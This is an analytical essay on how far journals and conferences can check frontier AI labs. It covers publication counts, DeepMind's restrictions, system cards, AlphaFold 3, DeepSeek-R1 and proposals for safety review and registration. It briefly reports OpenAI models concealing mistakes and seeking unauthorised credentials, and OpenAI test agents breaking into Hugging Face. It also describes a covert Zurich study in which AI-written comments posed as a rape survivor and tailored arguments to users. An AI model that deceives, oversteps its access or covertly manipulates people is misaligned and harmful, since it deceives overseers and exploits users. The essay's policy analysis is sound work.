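When a conference rejects a university researcher's paper, the researcher loses a publication that an employer or funder would have counted. Frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, answer mainly to customers and investors. A refusal can hurt a lab only to the extent that the lab benefits from publishing, and labs differ widely in how much they publish.

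### How much the labs publish

Google still publishes heavily. By its own tallies, it had about 400 papers accepted at the three leading machine learning conferences in eight months: over 175 at NeurIPS (Google Research, *Google at NeurIPS 2025*, 2025), over 130 at ICML (Google Research, *Google at ICML 2026*, 2026) and at least 95 at ICLR (Google Research, *Google at ICLR 2026*, 2026). The NeurIPS figure equals about 3% of that year's main track. These counts combine Google DeepMind, the company's main AI lab, with Google Research, and presumably include papers that university co-authors mostly wrote.

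OpenAI publishes much less, although other researchers cite its papers often. Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers* reported that John Ioannidis of Stanford University and two colleagues counted the papers of 317 AI companies worth over $1 billion. OpenAI received 39.4% of all citations to these companies' papers, and 30 of its papers had more than 200 citations each. Yet only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had written five or more papers. More than half of the 317 companies had never led a paper.

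The team also found almost no correlation (0.017) between a company's valuation and its number of papers, and concluded that investors pay virtually no attention to academic output. Most companies in the sample are far smaller than OpenAI, so this is only weak evidence about what investors in a frontier lab want. The study is a preprint, and it misses research that companies circulated only internally.

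Rankings of companies depend heavily on which papers the researchers include. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 analysis of conference papers, ranked Microsoft Research Asia first with 612 papers and Amazon tenth with 21. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was in the top ten. The ranking is a poor guide to total output, however, because it credits Google with only 57 papers, a third of the number Google itself gave for a single NeurIPS conference.

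OpenAI can release its papers without waiting for peer review, and it often does. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) examined 180 OpenAI publications and found 137 on a preprint server and 43 on the company's own website. Some of the preprints later went through peer review at a conference.

### Tighter rules at Google DeepMind

In spring 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The report relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). According to an extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), "strategic" papers about generative AI now had to wait six months before publication, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper should be published.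 Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* quotes a current researcher who could not imagine the company now releasing its paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

Some of the restrictions seem to have protected Google's reputation more than its technology. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that DeepMind held back work that showed Google's own models performing worse, and research that highlighted weaknesses in OpenAI's models. If that is right, conference reviewers see only the work the company has chosen to release, much as doctors once saw mainly the favourable drug trials.

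DeepMind replied that the rules tell researchers early what they can publish and that the lab still publishes hundreds of papers a year, according to the blogger Berkowitz in *Shifting Tides Google DeepMind Reportedly Slows Research Publications to Sharpen Competitive Edge*. Google's conference tallies make the second point believable, but a company can publish hundreds of papers and still withhold the few that would help its rivals or embarrass it.

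The commercial pressure has continued. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that within a year Google had given other jobs to most of the original AlphaFold authors, whose papers described DeepMind's work on predicting the shapes of proteins (relayed in PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*).

Companies in general are still posting papers. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) estimates that AI preprints from industry roughly doubled in 2024 and rose by another 20% in 2025. Those figures cover firms of every kind, so an embargo on a few strategic papers would not show up in them.

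### System cards and web reports

A lab that does not want to wait for reviewers can post a preprint, publish a report on its website or release a system card, which is the lab's own account of a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. The lab decides what the card includes and when to release it.

At an international summit in 2024, Google and other companies promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks. In 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document that describes these, and published a simplified six-page version three weeks after the public could first use the model, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). Nobody could hold back Gemini the way a journal editor can hold a paper until its authors supply a missing section, and the lawmakers could only complain afterwards.

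Labs also choose which failures to reveal. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six incidents from the previous six months in which its models had, among other things, concealed mistakes and sought credentials they were not authorised to have. Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* noted that no industry-wide standard required this disclosure. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) described a study that found AI companies were withholding key information.

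### Revenue and the value of a paper

Anthropic's revenue rose to $16.96 billion in the three months to September 2026, from $11.56 billion in the previous quarter, as Financial Express reported from the company's filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (*Anthropic revised S-1*, 2026). Anthropic still made an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter, and its growth was slowing (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). OpenAI's income is less certain. Axios put its annual recurring revenue near $70 billion in September 2026, citing unnamed sources, and OpenAI did not respond when Reuters asked about the figure. Recurring revenue also projects current income over a whole year, so the figure is not directly comparable with Anthropic's quarterly revenue.

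Papers may bring in some money by making a lab look serious. But customers can try a model before they pay, so an AI lab has less to lose from a journal's refusal than a drug company, which needs published trials to persuade doctors.

In the earlier model, a lab gains by skipping review when *q*(1 − *s*)*V* < *r*(*O* + *V*) + *C*. The labs' record suggests that *s*, the share of credit a substitute outlet restores, is high, and that *O*, a project's value by other routes, is far larger than *V*, the value of publication. Suppose the terms favour the journals as much as possible: they refuse every unreviewed paper (*q* = 1), no substitute exists (*s* = 0), and review has no drawback except the risk that it stops the project (*C* = 0). Suppose also that publication is worth $100 million to Anthropic, an invented figure, and that the project brings in one quarter's revenue. Anthropic would still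 skip any review with more than about a 0.6% chance of stopping the project. Revenue is not profit, but if the project were worth a tenth as much, the threshold would still be below 6%.

### Research that never reaches an editor

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack first, and the following week OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had been responsible. OpenAI gave a talk about the incident in August at Black Hat, a security conference, and released a 37-page report on 26 August. The research groups METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis the same day, though Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. No journal or conference blocked the test, because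 OpenAI did not need one to run it.

For the same reason, editors are unlikely to see other dangerous work. Labs have a commercial motive to hide methods that rivals could copy and a safety motive to hide methods that criminals could use. Both motives are strongest for the most capable systems.

Labs may also stop releasing some models. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarised a November 2026 Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most capable internal models. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, or whether to train them at all. A lab that never releases a model may see no reason to write a system card for it, and outsiders would then know least about the models that most worried the lab's own staff.

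### Why a lab might still need papers

Researchers at AI labs have their own reasons to publish. A paper is often the only part of their work that a future employer can read, so someone who spends five years on secret projects has little to show for them. Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* recounts that for about a decade technology companies recruited academics by promising that they could continue to publish, before the leading AI firms began asking employees for secrecy. If a conference refused all of a lab's papers, its researchers might leave for a competitor whose papers were still welcome.

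Losing even a few employees could be expensive for a lab. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026 and revenue of more than $6.6 million per employee over the previous year. If a ban on its papers drove away 1% of its employees, about 53 people, and revenue fell in proportion, the company would lose around $350 million a year. The loss could be much larger if the people who left were those who design its models.

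This is probably the best reason to think the model undervalues publication. But with the other generous assumptions unchanged, the threat of losing 1% of revenue would persuade Anthropic to accept a review only if it had no more than about a 1% chance of stopping the company's main project. Far more researchers would have to leave before the threat matched the value of a flagship model.

There is also little sign that secrecy has made hiring difficult. Anthropic's headcount grew by about 170% in the year to September 2026, although some recruits may have been attracted by the research it releases on its own website. In June 2026 The Information reported that Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, was trying to reverse a years-long drain of talent and wanted academics to publish openly instead of joining large technology companies.

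Outside collaborators give the labs a different reason to accept review. Ioannidis and his colleagues identified 1,988 company authors, 38% of whom also held a post at a university or research institute. *From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that many leading NeurIPS authors combined academic roles with positions at major AI labs. A professor whose university requires ethics approval may need it for a joint study even if the company does not require it. However, about half of the 1,988 company authors had no outside post, so a lab could assign a sensitive experiment to such staff.

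Finally, independent review makes a scientific claim more believable. Ioannidis criticised Theranos, a blood-testing company, for claims that no peer-reviewed paper supported, and the company later turned out to be a fraud. A lab that wants scientists to rely on its discoveries has good reason to let outsiders check them. Theranos is an awkward example for supporters of gatekeeping, though, because investors had valued it at $9 billion without peer-reviewed papers.

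### DeepSeek-R1, AlphaFold 3 and 722 manuscripts

The Chinese company DeepSeek submitted R1, a language model trained to work through problems step by step, for peer review. It released the model and a preprint in January 2025, and *Nature* published the paper in September after eight reviewers had examined it. In response to their comments, the authors added technical details and described how they had tested the model's safety. They also told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, as some had alleged since its release.

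DeepSeek evidently thought *Nature*'s approval was worth months of work, and the reviewers obtained information the company had not volunteered. But people had been downloading R1 since January. If *Nature* had rejected the paper, DeepSeek would have lost some prestige and a chance to answer its critics, while the model would have remained in use. The safety questions also came too late to affect the original release.

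Google DeepMind had more bargaining power over AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, including possible drugs. *Nature* published the paper in May 2024 without the code, although the journal's policy normally requires authors to make code available. Scientists could use the model only through a website that limited what they could ask and how often. One of the reviewers, Roland Dunbrack, complained that he had asked for the code during peer review and not received it.

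More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter of protest. *Nature*'s editors defended their exception partly by arguing that companies fund much of the world's research and that journals should encourage them to submit it for review. That aim is reasonable, but it means the journal needed the company's paper too. DeepMind soon promised to release the code within six months, and did so that November for non-commercial use. The scientists' protest seems to have brought about this release, which the journal's own rule had not done.

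In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts without using journals. They were written by a model that the public could not use, and many included proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. In its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI warned that results without such a proof could contain errors.

A lab can avoid referees more easily in mathematics than in most fields, because software can do much of their checking and can also check proofs that no referee could read. The commentator Zvi wrote in *AI #196* in November that Anthropic had shortened a claimed Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. His account needs independent confirmation, and mathematicians would still have to check that the statement in Lean was the right one. They can do that without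 a journal, and a journal's refusal would not make a correct proof wrong.

Biology and medicine are different, because no program can confirm that a predicted drug works in a patient. Journals therefore probably have the most influence over labs that make claims in those fields. But a lab can still choose which results to submit, and the AlphaFold 3 dispute suggests that editors may relax their rules for a paper they badly want.

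### Two persuasion experiments on one forum

Researchers at the University of Zurich and at OpenAI both used ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, to study how well AI can change people's minds. Users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their view, they mark it with a symbol called a delta.

Between November 2024 and March 2025 the Zurich team secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on the forum. It used some of the accounts to pose as people with relevant experience, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. For some replies, it used a second model to guess the other user's age, sex, ethnicity and politics from old posts. The forum prohibited undisclosed AI comments, and its moderators learned about the study only when the researchers told them afterwards.

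OpenAI worked with copies of old discussions. According to its system cards for o1 and o3-mini, it asked the models to reply to posts from the forum and had human graders compare their replies with replies written by people. It rated the models' replies as more persuasive than roughly 80% to 90% of the human ones.

| | University of Zurich | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Readers of the AI's arguments | Users in live discussions, who did not know about the study | Graders whose task was to rate arguments |
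| Target of the arguments | The real person who had posted | A hypothetical user, based on an old post |
| Measure of success | Deltas from the users themselves | Graders' scores |
| Where the results appeared | Nowhere formally, though a draft circulated | System cards |

The Zurich study put live users at risk in a way that OpenAI's did not. People may have shared painful experiences with an invented victim, or changed their political views after reading a reply that a machine had tailored to them. OpenAI's test did not deceive anyone on the forum, although the people whose posts it used had not agreed to that either. The moderators contrasted the Zurich study with OpenAI's less intrusive method.

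The Zurich team consulted an ethics committee, which advised them to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the forum's rules, but the advice was not binding. According to the moderators, the researchers later switched to personalised arguments without consulting the committee again. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first argued that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. After a public outcry and a legal threat from Reddit, the researchers agreed not to publish.

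The forum's users, Reddit and the university put pressure on the researchers without any journal having to refuse the paper, and they could have done so whether or not an editor objected. Academics could still lose a paper they had spent months preparing, and others planning similar studies may take that loss as a warning.

OpenAI had no comparable paper to lose. It reported its results in documents that needed no editor's approval, and in April 2025 it dropped persuasion from the dangerous capabilities that its safety framework tracks. OpenAI's conduct was better, so this pair of studies doesn't show that it escaped punishment for the same conduct. If a company ran a secret experiment on live users, Reddit could still sue it and regulators could investigate, but withholding publication would add very little.

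### Requiring a statement of internal safety review

Journals and conferences could ask company authors to state whether anyone reviewed the project's safety before it began, who did so and what they decided. This would extend the NeurIPS checklist to dangers that an ethics committee would not normally consider. Because NeurIPS keeps authors anonymous, the chairs would have to read the statement in confidence.

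A lab would lose a little staff time and would have to admit if no review had taken place. Most labs would probably comply because the rule would not let anyone stop the project, just as drug companies complied when journals required trial registration. The statement would also give outsiders a specific claim to check if something later went wrong.

Peer reviewers could not verify it. NeurIPS (2025) recruited 641 ethics reviewers, and none of them had a right to inspect a company's files. Outside evaluators who work inside the labs would be best placed to check. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed that idea in September 2026, and the commentator Zvi later wrote in *AI #197* that OpenAI had announced it would allow at least some form of it.

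The independence of outside evaluators is in doubt. The labs choose them, and two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, for fear of losing trade secrets (*Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight*, 2026). According to RBC-Ukraine's summary of the Reuters report, *Контроль вместо безопасности*, after the Hugging Face incident OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the outside assessment and removed confidential information, but the researchers maintained that their main conclusions had survived. More than 200 scientists and researchers have signed a letter calling for fully independent assessments and protection from retaliation.

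A modest version, in which an evaluator only confirms a lab's statement, could avoid much of this dispute. The evaluator would need to publish only the date and outcome of the internal review, which would reveal few trade secrets. Judging the review's quality would require much more access and would restart the argument over redactions.

### Registering high-risk experiments in advance

A second proposal borrows more directly from clinical trials. Labs would register certain experiments before starting them, such as tests of a model's ability to attack computer systems with its safeguards switched off. Journals and conferences would refuse papers about any experiment that a lab had registered late or not at all.

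The registry could verify when an entry arrived, but someone else would have to find the missing experiments. Researchers used ethics committees' files to find unregistered trials. Labs have no similar outside record, so the checker would need access to the labs' internal records of training and testing. An embedded evaluator might have that access. A regulator could demand it, but only if a law gave it the power.

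A lab would lose some secrecy, since its rivals could infer its plans from a public registry entry. Merck made a similar complaint about disclosing the outcomes of its early trials. The registry could partly meet this objection by sealing entries for a year or two and letting only a trusted body see them until then. It should also seal details that would help an attacker, perhaps for longer.

A journal's threat to refuse publication would affect only the experiments that a lab might want to publish. An AI lab can often decide at the start never to publish a dangerous experiment, whereas a drug company cannot tell in advance which trials it will want to publish. Registration would cover the unpublished AI experiments only if a government or a major customer required it.

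### Refusing papers or sponsorship from firms that decline

Conferences could put more pressure on labs by refusing every paper from a company that would not accept the first two rules. They could also refuse its sponsorship. Google was a Diamond Sponsor of NeurIPS in 2025 and of ICML and ICLR in 2026, which gave it visibility and a booth in front of thousands of possible recruits.

The organisers could enforce this themselves, because they know whether a company has signed an agreement and whether it has paid for a booth. They would still depend on somebody else to find out whether the company was keeping its promises.

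The penalty would hurt the wrong company most. By its own figures, Google would lose about 400 papers across the three conferences, while a lab that already publishes most of its work on its own website would lose very little. A lab could also limit the penalty by submitting fewer papers, which might make the field more secretive. Academics who write papers with company researchers would suffer too if the conferences refused those papers.

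Organisers would have to decide how closely a paper must be connected to the company before they refuse it. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) estimates that industry funded about 9% of papers at top AI conferences in 2022. If the rule covered every paper the company funded, it would affect many university teams that had no say in the company's safety decisions. If it covered only papers by full-time employees, the company could still sponsor research through a university.

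Refusing sponsorship would harm fewer bystanders but would also hurt the labs less. They could recruit at their own events, and losing a booth would barely affect Anthropic, which has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing. The conferences would have to replace the money, and one that acted alone might lose sponsors and authors to the other two.

Universities may be better placed to apply this pressure. They could allow their staff to hold a second post at a lab only if the lab registered its high-risk experiments and let an outsider check that it had done so. A lab that refused would risk losing researchers, including some it could not easily replace. Many universities would have to act against their own interests to impose this condition, because they want the labs' money, computing power and jobs for their graduates.
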